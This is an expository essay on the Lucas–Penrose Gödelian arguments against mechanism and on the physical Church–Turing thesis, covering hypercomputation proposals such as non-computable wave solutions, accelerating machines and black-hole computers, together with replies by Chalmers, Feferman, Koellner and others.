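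C. H. Whiteley's two-page reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compared his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". It is remembered for a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it appears to be true, and everyone else can say so. By Lucas's standard, other people can then do something that he can't, though nobody would conclude that they have a different kind of mind. The parallel is imperfect because Gödel's sentence is a statement of arithmetic, while Whiteley's depends on informal notions of assertion and consistency and resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Lucas could also reply that his challenge concerns machines with an exact specification, which he himself lacks. Still, the example makes it hard to argue that something is a machine just because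 it can't assert one truth that outsiders can see.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's argument, if successful, would refute the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Lucas himself, however, allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might one day have a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly, though he would then no longer call it a machine "within the meaning of the act". This exception does not cover digital computers, which remain equivalent to Turing machines no matter how complicated their programs are.

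### Why the ladder does not carry a person past every machine

Lucas foresaw that a mechanist might add each new Gödel sentence to the machine, or build in an operation that keeps adding them automatically. He replied that the improved machine is still a definite machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own, and that "the mind always has the last word". The successive machines form the same kind of ladder as the theories above PA, and in Lucas's argument the person is always one step ahead.

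A person who climbs by a rule has no lasting advantage, because a machine can follow the same rule. To stay ahead, the person must keep finding names for steps that the rule does not reach, and must be able to tell genuine names from bogus ones. Turing's treatment of Fermat's last theorem shows how hard it is to tell them apart. He could convert any statement that all numbers pass a mechanical test into a program that names a genuine step only if the statement is true. "This program never stops" is such a statement, because it means that the program is still running after every finite number of moves. A general method for recognising genuine names would therefore solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. If people have such a method, they are beyond Turing machines, but the ladder gives no reason to think that they do.

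In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result. Using a stronger kind of new axiom, which roughly lets one pass from "the system proves each case" to "all cases hold", he showed that every true statement of arithmetic has a proof somewhere on the ladder. The proofs depend on choosing the right names for the infinite steps, and choosing them correctly in every case is again a non-computable task, so the result does not show that a human could reach every truth.

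The philosopher David Lewis raised a related difficulty for Lucas in 1969. *Using Kreisel’s Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) summarises their exchange. Lewis defined "Lucas arithmetic" as ordinary arithmetic plus the kind of inference Lucas claimed he could make. Lucas can prove the Gödel sentence of whatever machine he faces only if he can prove the theorems of this system. Its rules are infinitary, so a single proof may need infinitely many premises, and Lewis doubted that a finite person could check them all. Lucas answered in 1970 that Lewis had missed the dialectical character of the argument, in which the mechanist must first commit to a machine. Lewis replied in 1979 that this order makes no difference, because Lucas still cannot prove the Gödel sentence of the machine he is said to be. A finite person can presumably verify part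 of Lucas arithmetic, but no one in the exchange showed that verifying this part is beyond every machine.

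## 1980 to 2002: physical processes that a Turing machine might not reproduce

An argument from physics supports the premise that human abilities are computable more directly than any argument about mathematicians. Suppose a Turing machine can simulate every physical process as accurately as we like. The brain is a physical object, so a Turing machine can simulate it, including whatever happens in it when someone judges that a formal system is consistent. The premise then follows, and we don't have to examine each human ability separately.

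This supposition is called the physical Church–Turing thesis. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each published a version of it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines them into the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. This is a claim about the laws of nature, unlike the original Church–Turing thesis, and a single real process that no Turing machine could simulate in this way would refute it.

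### Gandy's principles for machines

Turing's analysis of the human calculator relied on human limits, such as the fact that a person alters one symbol at a time. Machines don't have to share those limits. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, every cell updates at once, however big the grid is. In 1980 Robin Gandy replaced Turing's human limits with four principles about machines, which run roughly as follows:

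1. Each state of the machine has a finite description, and a fixed rule determines the next state.
2. The machine may have parts made of smaller parts, but only down to a fixed number of levels.
3. There is a limit on the number of types of basic part.
4. What happens to a part in one step depends only on its immediate surroundings.

The fourth principle reflects the physical assumptions that parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. If both hold, only a limited number of parts can affect any given part within one step.

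Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that satisfies all four principles. A limited neighbourhood built from limited types of part can take only finitely many forms, so a finite table can list what happens next in each. The Turing machine looks up the device's neighbourhoods one at a time and writes out the next state of the whole. It may need a billion steps to reproduce one step of the device. Gandy also showed that weakening the principles in almost any way allows devices that can calculate every function on the whole numbers, including the non-computable ones.

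Gandy made clear that his theorem doesn't cover machines in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods can be any length and messengers can travel at any speed, or analogue machines, whose states vary continuously. The exclusion of analogue machines matters more for brains. Nerve signals are slow and local enough to satisfy Gandy's fourth principle, but voltages and chemical concentrations in neurons vary continuously, at least in the usual descriptions. His theorem therefore applies to a brain only if a finite, discrete description leaves out nothing that matters.

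### Deutsch's principle and the quantum computer

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, made a claim about all physical systems, not just machines. His principle is that one universal computer, operating by what he called "finite means", could perfectly simulate any finite physical system that can exist. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original, even statistically. A machine operates by finite means if its steps cannot become arbitrarily short, each step involves only a finite part of it, and its rule can be stated finitely.

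By this standard a Turing machine cannot simulate classical physical systems, because each has a continuum of possible states and one can write only countably many different inputs on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, given what was then known about the forces of nature, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

Deutsch found that quantum computers and Turing machines compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. We can describe the state of a quantum computer with *n* quantum bits using 2^*n* numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of *n* zeros and ones. Each step of the program changes the amplitudes by fixed arithmetic, and the final amplitudes give the probability of each possible output. A Turing machine can do that arithmetic as accurately as necessary to work out which answer the quantum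 computer would probably give.

A system of 300 quantum bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could run the simulation this way. A quantum computer doesn't have to write the amplitudes down, which is why it can be much faster at some tasks. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers that needs far fewer steps than the ordinary methods known at the time. If brains were quantum computers, an ordinary computer might be too slow to imitate them, but their abilities would still be computable.

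The general rules of quantum theory alone do not guarantee this result. Michael Nielsen pointed out that they allow an operation that takes a program's number and a single bit, and flips the bit if the program ever stops. The rules in effect require an isolated system to evolve reversibly, and this operation is reversible because doing it twice restores the original bit. Nobody knows of a force that would carry it out, and Deutsch's requirement of finite means excludes it. So the case for the physical thesis depends on the particular interactions physicists have found.

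Deutsch accepted that his principle was empirical and that logic does not forbid a machine that computes a non-computable function. A physical theory might predict that a certain device can tell, within a fixed time, whether any given program stops. The theory would be refuted if an ordinary computer finished a program that the device had classed as endless. If the theory kept passing its tests, people would have reason to trust the device because a well-tested theory explained how it worked, which is the same sort of reason they have to trust a pocket calculator. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have since rejected Deutsch's principle, but most of the early work looked for specific processes that would violate it.

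### A wave with a non-computable height

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a candidate in the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound and other waves. They proved that a wave can start from computable data and later take a non-computable value.

A simple example of the same type starts with a disturbance at rest whose height *f*(*r*) depends only on the distance *r* from a centre. If waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the equation gives the height at the centre at time *t* as *f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. At time 1, this height is *f*(1) + *f*′(1).

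Now number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, run them all in turns, and note the number of each program that stops. Call the first number on this list *a*(1), the second *a*(2), and so on. Build *f* by adding up infinitely many ripples, where the *k*-th ripple is

2^(−*a*(*k*)) × 2^(−*k*) × sin(2^*k* × (*r* − 1)),

and fade them all out smoothly near the centre. The *k*-th ripple is less than 2^(−*k*) high, so the first fifty are enough to give *f* to about fifteen decimal places, and *f* is computable. At *r* = 1 every ripple has height zero, but the *k*-th has slope 2^(−*a*(*k*)). The total slope is a number whose *n*-th binary digit is 1 if program *n* ever stops and 0 if it doesn't. After one unit of time, the height of the wave at the centre is exactly this number, and no Turing machine can compute it.

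The example works only because *f* is not smooth enough. We can estimate a slope by measuring how much *f* rises over a short distance, and if we know a limit on how quickly the slope can change, we know how short the distance has to be. This *f* has no such limit. Its ripples get finer without end, and a very late one can still change the slope a lot, because a program with a low number may run for a very long time before it stops. If there were a known limit on the second derivative of *f*, the height at the centre would be computable.

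The result also depends on how closeness to *f* is measured. The machine gets the height of *f* nearly right everywhere, but two functions can have nearly the same height and very different slopes. Physicists usually measure a wave by its energy, which depends on slopes, and by that measure *f* is already not computable. Pour-El and Richards later proved that when closeness is measured by energy, computable starting data always produce a computable wave. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong obtained similar results for other measures in 2002 and doubted that a wave computer could compute anything a Turing machine can't.

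Someone would also have to prepare the wave. To set up the first thousand ripples, they would need to have already found a thousand programs that stop, so the wave would only give them back information they had put in. If *r* is in metres, the ripples after about the thirty-fifth are shorter than the width of an atom, so no sound wave could carry them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the physical possibility of starting conditions like Pour-El and Richards's as an open question. Even if they are possible, anyone using them to argue that people can do something Turing machines can't would need to find such a wave in the brain and explain how thinking uses it.

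### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

The accelerating Turing machine halves the time it takes with every step. If the first step takes one second, its timetable is:

| Step | Length of step (seconds) | Total time so far (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1 7/8 |
| *n* | 1/2^(*n*−1) | 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1) |

The running total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … seconds gets as close to two seconds as we like without reaching it, so the infinite sum equals two seconds.

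The arithmetic is correct, but the steps soon become too short for any known machinery. The hundredth step takes about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ seconds, and in that time light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton. Gandy's assumptions rule the machine out because, if parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed, each step must take some minimum time.

Newton's laws set no maximum speed, so an accelerating machine is harder to rule out under them. In 2001 Brian Davies described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which does the same, and so on forever. The machine would work if matter were infinitely divisible, but matter consists of atoms.

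Warren Smith's example needs only gravity. Two point masses can get arbitrarily close together, and they release more energy the closer they get. In 1992 Zhihong Xia proved that this energy can send five point masses infinitely far apart in a finite time without a collision. One mass shuttles between two orbiting pairs, making infinitely many trips, each faster than the last. Smith used this kind of motion to outline a proof that no Turing machine can simulate Newtonian point masses in general. Real stars and planets have a size, so they would collide, and they can't go faster than light. Smith also found that a Turing machine could simulate the motion once he added some relativistic effects to the laws.

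### A computer in orbit around a black hole

Relativity rules out infinitely fast signals, but it allows clocks to run at different rates, which suggests a way to give a computer endless time without speeding it up. Itamar Pitowsky discussed the idea in a 1987 lecture, and Mark Hogarth developed it in the 1990s. Etesi and Németi worked it out for a rotating black hole in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002).

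In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer takes only a finite time by theirs to reach a point where the computer's entire run lies in their past. Etesi and Németi's design uses a rotating black hole, which has an outer and an inner horizon. The computer stays in a circular orbit around the black hole while the observer falls in. Any signal the computer sends, however late, reaches the observer before they cross the inner horizon.

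Suppose the computer searches all the theorems of standard set theory for a contradiction and sends a signal only if it finds one. An observer who reaches the inner horizon without receiving a signal knows that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The same setup solves the halting problem. The black hole has to rotate or carry an electric charge, because in one that does neither, a late signal would have to travel faster than light to reach the observer before they hit the singularity at the centre.

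Etesi and Németi responded to two known objections. The first is that incoming light gains energy without limit as the observer nears the inner horizon, so a computer that kept transmitting would destroy the observer. They replied that their computer sends at most one short coded message, whose energy stays finite. The second is that tidal forces might tear the observer apart. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, they cited a calculation that these forces would stretch an object by no more than one part in 10⁵⁵.

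They admitted that they had left out quantum effects. The latest signals would have to arrive within intervals shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which it may make no sense to measure time. Black holes also evaporate, so even one of ten million solar masses, which would last roughly 10⁸⁸ years, could not support a computation that never ends. Németi and two colleagues nevertheless suggested in 2009 that people might one day build such a computer, a claim that Copeland and Oron Shagrir call highly controversial.

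Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent every scheme of this kind from working. The simplest scheme needs no black hole. The computer coasts while the observer accelerates away and returns. The observer has then aged less than the computer, like the travelling twin in the twin paradox. But according to quantum theory, an accelerating observer feels heat, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If *T* is the highest temperature the observer can survive, then in suitable units the natural logarithm of the speed-up is at most π*T* times the time that passes for the observer.

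For an observer who can stand room temperature, this limit allows a speed-up of e to the power 10¹⁴ within one second. But the speed-up is always finite, so an endless computation can't be completed in a finite time for the observer. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several other spacetimes, including some in which relativity alone would allow infinite speed-up, and conclude that these limits rule out hypercomputation by this route. Their argument relies partly on conjectures about quantum gravity, for which there is no settled theory, and it assumes that the observer has a body. It makes the black-hole computer look much less likely, but it isn't a proof from established physics.

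### From black holes to brains

Etesi and Németi also state the thesis that "every mental activity of human beings realizes Turing-computable functions". They add that if the brain completely determines everything the mind produces, the thesis becomes that the human brain realises Turing-computable functions. They trace the idea back to Descartes and include it only for completeness.

Their main argument is that some versions of the Church–Turing thesis depend on which physical theory we assume. They think a machine could compute a non-computable function in general relativity but not in classical mechanics, though Smith's point masses put the claim about classical mechanics in doubt. They apply the argument to artificial computing systems and to what people could ever find out about the consistency of set theory, but not to the brain. A version of the thesis about the brain presumably depends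 on physics too, but the orbiting computer gives no reason to doubt that version, because human thinking doesn't involve a rotating black hole. At most, such a computer would give people a new instrument, which an AI system could use as well.

Defending the premise therefore takes much less than the full physical thesis. It is enough that a Turing machine can simulate the processes that matter in a brain, which is small, warm and slow, closely enough to reproduce what people can do. A hypercomputer near a black hole would refute the full thesis but not this narrower claim.

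In 2015, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain theoretical family, whether it has a spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest state. Their proof encodes the halting problem in the interactions between atoms in an infinite lattice, and they acknowledged that the model is artificial. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) explain in *Communications of the ACM* that a Turing machine may still be able to simulate each process involved. Similarly, we can simulate a computer step by step even though no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Some questions about a brain's unlimited future might likewise be undecidable even if every moment of its activity were computable.

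### An unproved default

In *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, Ord (2024) calls the physical thesis the default hypothesis in computer science and physics, though unproved, and derives a surprising consequence from it. The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives for each number *n* the longest time that any two-symbol Turing machine with *n* states can run on an initially blank tape before stopping, ignoring machines that never stop. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and it eventually outgrows every computable function.

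Suppose the intervals between a lamp's flashes grew faster than the Busy Beaver function. We could then find out whether a machine with *n* states ever stops by running it for as many steps as there are seconds in the *n*-th interval. For all but perhaps the first few values of *n*, a machine still running after that would never stop. The lamp would let us solve the halting problem, so if the physical thesis is true, no such lamp can exist, even though it needs no great speed or energy. Ord concludes that no directly measurable quantity can grow faster than the Busy Beaver function, and that there are similar limits on how slowly a quantity can grow without bound or approach a fixed value. He conjectures that these limits are laws of nature.

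These laws would be hard to test, because any finite series of flashes fits some computable pattern. Ord also allows that perhaps no measurable quantity in our universe can grow forever, in which case the limits would never apply.

Nobody has observed a hypercomputer. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) attributes their absence to the Church–Turing thesis, but that thesis places no limit on machines. Established laws of physics rule out particular designs, but none rules out hypercomputers in general. Copeland and Shagrir write that there is "not a shred of evidence" that the universe violates even the strongest version of the physical thesis, but that it would be premature to call that version true. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Copeland called it an "open empirical question" whether any real machine can go beyond Turing machines.

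The evidence somewhat favors the view that a Turing machine could reproduce the brain's physical processes, because the proposed counterexamples require infinitely fine ripples, point masses or endless time, and nobody has found any of these in a brain. Some theorists have still looked for non-computable processes in the brain. Neural networks can compute things that Turing machines can't if their connection strengths are infinitely precise real numbers, and Roger Penrose has proposed that quantum states in the brain collapse in a way no Turing machine can simulate.

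## 1989 to 2026: Penrose's case that mathematical understanding is not computable

Since *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that people understand mathematics in a way that no Turing machine can reproduce. He made the case at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It combines a logical argument that descends from Lucas's with a proposal about physics, meant to explain how brains could do what no Turing machine can. In a reply to nine commentators on the second book, Penrose (1996) wrote that he had separate reasons for the physical proposal but was prepared, for the moment, to let it depend on whether the logical argument succeeded.

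### A procedure applied to itself

The programs that take one whole number as input can be numbered, so (*q*, *n*) can stand for the run of program *q* on input *n*. Some runs never stop. Stapp's *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* gives the example of a program that looks for the smallest whole number that is not a sum of *n* squares. It stops at 7 when *n* is 3, but it never stops when *n* is 4, because every whole number is a sum of four squares.

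Penrose's simpler argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose *A* is a sound program for recognising runs that never stop. Given *q* and *n*, it stops only if the run (*q*, *n*) never stops. It may miss some of these runs, but it is never wrong.
2. Always give *A* the same number twice. It then needs only one input, so it is one of the numbered programs. Call its number *k*. The run (*k*, *n*) is *A* examining the run (*n*, *n*).
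3. In particular, the run (*k*, *k*) is *A* examining the run (*k*, *k*).
4. If this run stopped, then *A* would have stopped while examining it, and since *A* is never wrong, the run would never stop. That is a contradiction, so the run never stops.
5. *A* therefore never stops when it examines (*k*, *k*), and so it misses a case that we have just worked out.

The mathematics in Penrose's argument is correct. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, describes it as a variant of the standard proof that no machine solves the halting problem, and very close to a general form of Gödel's theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1943. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

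The word "knowably" matters because we can be sure that the run (*k*, *k*) never stops only if we are sure that *A* is sound. This is another form of Putnam's objection to Lucas. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts Penrose's conclusion but sees no threat to AI in it, because if some sound program captures our reasoning, we should expect to be unable to establish that it is sound.

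Stapp thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, when it assumes that one program *A* covers every case. Each time a mathematician knows that a run never stops, a computation in the brain may have produced that knowledge, but it could be a different computation each time, with no finite rule for choosing among them. This objection seems weak against anyone who believes that a single program could simulate the whole mathematician, because that program can serve as *A* if we give it the question and make it stop when the simulated mathematician answers "never".

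Stapp's other, better point is that mathematicians don't know the rules that govern their own brains, so they can't work out the number *k*. They can conclude only that *some* number has this property, and Penrose doesn't show that a brain running a program couldn't reach that much weaker conclusion.

### Could the program be unknowable?

Penrose grants that people might be following a program whose soundness they could never establish. He calls this logically possible but very far-fetched, for three main reasons.

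Penrose first argues that mathematicians' methods are open to inspection. If a system *F* captures them, it consists of axioms and rules. Mathematicians would see that each axiom is true, and they would hardly rely on rules they considered dubious, so they could see that *F* is sound. Chalmers replies that *F* might be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network, with nothing in it that looks like an axiom. Any program that accepts statements can be converted into axioms and rules by a standard method, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program, and in that case nobody could check them by looking.

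The second reason concerns evolution. A program that matched human mathematics would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, since mathematicians can write down the Gödel sentence of those axioms and see why it should be true. Such questions made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival, so Penrose thinks natural selection must have favoured a general quality, understanding, which people later applied to set theory. That is plausible, but it supports only the claim that the ability is general. It doesn't rule out that a general ability to form, test and revise ideas is computable.

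Penrose also applies his argument to robots. An intelligent robot's finished program might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but its builders would know the procedures that produced it, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and simulated environments. He argues that those procedures would be enough to specify a formal system containing everything such robots would ever assert with full confidence. In a dialogue in *Shadows of the Mind*, a robot mathematician follows this reasoning, concludes that God must have planted its program through the chance elements in its construction, and goes mad. In 1996 Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as this one. Chatbots have since done so, and AI systems have proved hard theorems. Neither achievement refutes his logical argument, because it concerns what a robot could know about its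 own soundness.

### Mistakes

Mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map, and the logical system on which Gottlob Frege tried to found arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. Turing had pointed out that Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never make mistakes.

Penrose answers that mistakes in mathematics are correctable. Kempe's failed proof supplied an important ingredient of the successful one in 1976. Penrose's argument is about what mathematicians can perceive in principle, and he thinks they measure their work against an impersonal standard that they can normally recognise, given time. He asks how merely computational beings could have access to that standard if it is beyond computation.

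One answer is that an ordinary program can approach a non-computable standard by correcting itself, for example by guessing which programs stop and revising its guesses. So being able to correct mistakes doesn't show that mathematicians are more than machines. Such a program can't tell when its verdict is final, and a defender of Penrose could say that mathematicians can. Mathematicians usually can for a short proof, but Frege thought his system was consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it.

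Penrose also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding" would collapse. But Feferman's research suggests that all the mathematics used in science can be carried out in a system no less trustworthy than Peano arithmetic. If so, a contradiction in the most ambitious parts of set theory would not undermine physics.

Chalmers prefers to grant that our underlying competence is sound and to look for a flaw in Penrose's argument that doesn't depend on human error. If error were the only flaw, we would have to be unsound to see the truth of some Gödel sentences, which he finds implausible.

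### Suppose I am *F*

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Penrose calls the central new one. He was surprised that only Chalmers, among the nine commentators, discussed it in detail. It starts from the supposition "I am *F*", which is shorthand for saying that the formal system *F* contains exactly what an idealised mathematician can prove:

1. Suppose I am *F*. My methods of proof are sound, so *F* is sound.
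2. Let *F*′ be *F* with the extra axiom "I am *F*". On this supposition the axiom is true, so *F*′ is sound too.
3. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true and *F*′ cannot prove it.
4. I have now proved something: if I am *F*, then the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. Since *F* contains everything I can prove, *F* proves this as well.
5. *F*′ has "I am *F*" as an axiom, so *F*′ proves its own Gödel sentence.
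6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not *F*. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

This improves on Lucas's argument because the mathematician doesn't have to inspect *F* and judge that it is sound. Its soundness follows from the supposition. Penrose also says that the mathematician need not *know* that they are *F*. If that is right, the argument answers Benacerraf's objection to Lucas that we might be machines whose program we cannot identify. Chalmers called the argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier ones and found no immediate knockdown reply.

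He eventually blamed step 1, in which the mathematician assumes their own soundness. With help from Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if the argument never mentions machines. Imagine a reasoner who can do arithmetic and think about their own beliefs. If they can assert something, they can also assert that they believe it, and they know this about themselves. They also know that they accept the simple logical consequences of their beliefs. Finally, they assert with complete confidence that they believe no contradiction. We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "I do not believe *G*".

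*G* amounts to the statement that the reasoner does not believe *G*. If they believed *G*, they would therefore believe both that they believed it and that they did not, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out too. Because they are certain that they believe no contradiction, they conclude that they don't believe *G*. But that conclusion amounts to *G*, so they now believe *G* and have contradicted themselves.

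This happens to any such reasoner, even one far more powerful than a Turing machine, so Chalmers thinks Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction he derived. Perhaps we are sound but can't know it "unassailably".

### Whether a restriction rescues the argument

Penrose replied that reasoners can safely trust themselves if they limit the kind of statement they pronounce on. For example, someone might announce all the true statements of the form "this program never stops" and nothing else. They can privately reflect that everything they announce is true without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence *G* does not have this form and they never have to announce it.

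The example shows that a limited kind of self-trust is consistent, but the new argument seems to depend on more than that. "I am *F*" is a statement about everything that people can prove, so it isn't a claim that some program never stops. Yet it is an axiom of *F*′, and in step 4 *F* must prove a statement that contains it.

In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern formalized the argument and came to the same conclusion. The argument relies on two principles about human provability, that whatever people can prove is true and that people can prove whatever the argument itself establishes. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown in the early 1960s that these principles are inconsistent if they apply to every sentence. Restricting them to sentences of arithmetic avoids the inconsistency but invalidates the steps about *F*′. Stern tried adding a separate notion of truth, with several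 restrictions on it, but the premises were still jointly inconsistent. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro had also found that the argument seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability.

Feferman found more ordinary errors in the book. Penrose had misclassified ω-consistency, a condition stronger than consistency, and had credited Barkley Rosser with Gödel's second theorem. He had also wrongly claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a counterexample. This system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but adding its Gödel sentence makes it inconsistent.

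Penrose accepted the corrections and said they affected none of his main arguments. Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and heuristics rather than by searching through all possible derivations. But he said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

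### Koellner's system and the replies to it

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested whether a better theory of truth would make the argument work, using a formal system called DTK. It builds on a theory that Feferman published in 2008, in which the usual rules for "true" apply only to sentences with a determinate truth value. This excludes paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is false". DTK also has a symbol, K, for what an idealised mathematician can prove.

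Koellner proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, so in this system either the mind surpasses every machine or there are questions it can never settle. He also proved that Penrose's new argument is invalid there. DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, so its principles are compatible with the mind being a machine and with its not being one. This remains true under stronger principles about human provability, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. He has acknowledged that nobody can survey every possible theory of truth, so his result doesn't exclude a successful argument in some other system.

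Stern found that in KF, a rival theory of truth, one can prove that the mind is not a machine. The proof uses the liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not true. Every system of classical logic proves "either the liar sentence holds or it does not". If people can prove exactly what some such system proves, and everything they can prove is true, then this either-or statement is true, which leads to a contradiction in KF. But the contradiction arises for any body of provable statements that includes classical logic, whether or not a machine could list it, so it has little to do with computation. KF also proves some sentences while proving that they are not true. Stern calls the feature his proof relies on pathological and does not find the argument convincing.

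Koellner rejected two steps in Penrose's argument because they apply rules for truth and provability to sentences without a determinate truth value. In *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), however, Corradini and Galvan argue that one can interpret those sentences over the formulas of arithmetic, which makes both steps legitimate.

Even so, the argument shows only that if a formal system can derive every arithmetical truth people know, then people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that it cannot derive. In a follow-up, *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain that under certain conditions the set of statements people can know must differ from the set any formal system can derive. People may surpass the system, or the system may surpass people, and in the second case people could never settle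 whether the system is consistent. This result is very weak as a limit on AGI, because a machine that could derive everything people know and more would satisfy it.

### A consistency proof inside arithmetic

All these arguments assume that a machine cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, rejects that assumption. He accepts Gödel's second theorem but disputes the usual reading of it.

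Artemov objects that Con(PA), the single sentence that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, is too strong. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain infinitely large "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, though it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Consistency concerns only actual, finite proofs, so Artemov replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on.

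He then gives a procedure that produces a proof of each statement in the series. Given any derivation, the procedure finds a limit on the complexity of its formulas. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all formulas at once. Using the definition for that limit, the procedure shows that every line of the derivation is true, so 0 = 1, which is not true, cannot be one of the lines. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this procedure always works, and Artemov counts that as Peano arithmetic proving its own consistency. He says the result dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument.

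That seems too strong. Peano arithmetic proves that each statement in the series has a proof, but it can't conclude that they are all true. Artemov himself shows that his method adds no new theorems. So Peano arithmetic still can't prove that the search for a contradiction in it never stops, while a person who trusts the axioms can assert this. Penrose's halting argument requires only this difference. Peano arithmetic also can't use the method to establish the consistency of the stronger system that has Con(PA) as an axiom.

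A further worry about such proofs is that a much simpler procedure, which just checks whether a number codes a contradiction, also passes the formal test. If the number does not, the check itself proves the required statement. If it does, the contradiction can be used to prove anything, including that statement. Artemov rules this procedure out by requiring a genuine informal argument behind the formal one, and says that choosing Con(PA) to express consistency takes the same kind of judgement. His paper does give a clear sense in which a system can check its own derivations. But the older reply, that nobody has shown people can recognise the soundness of the program they might be running, is a stronger objection to Penrose.

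### Why the collapse has to be non-computable

Penrose is looking for a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, and he doesn't think known physics contains one. In a summary of his 1989 book, he said the gap probably lies in "the no-man's-land between quantum and classical physics".

In quantum theory an object can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. An equation governs how the superposition develops, and a Turing machine can solve that equation as accurately as needed. When someone measures the object, they find it in one place, and the theory gives only the probability of each result. Physicists disagree about what happens to the superposition during measurement.

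Penrose's answer, objective reduction, is that large superpositions collapse on their own. If a mass is in two places at once, then so is its gravity, and in Einstein's theory this means a superposition of two shapes of space-time. Penrose thinks such a state is unstable. He estimates its lifetime as

τ ≈ ħ / *E*,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object in two places, *E* is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of it apart against their mutual gravity. A single carbon nucleus displaced by its own width has an *E* of about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so it would take some 300,000 years to collapse. Larger masses collapse sooner.

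Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff applied this to the brain and called the result orchestrated objective reduction. The proposed site is the microtubule, a hollow tube about 25 nanometres wide, made of the protein tubulin. Microtubules help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for moving material. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the tubulins in many neurons enter a shared superposition of shapes, which other molecules help to tune, or "orchestrate". They propose that when the superposition collapses, the resulting shapes adjust the strengths of the connections between neurons, and a moment of consciousness occurs.

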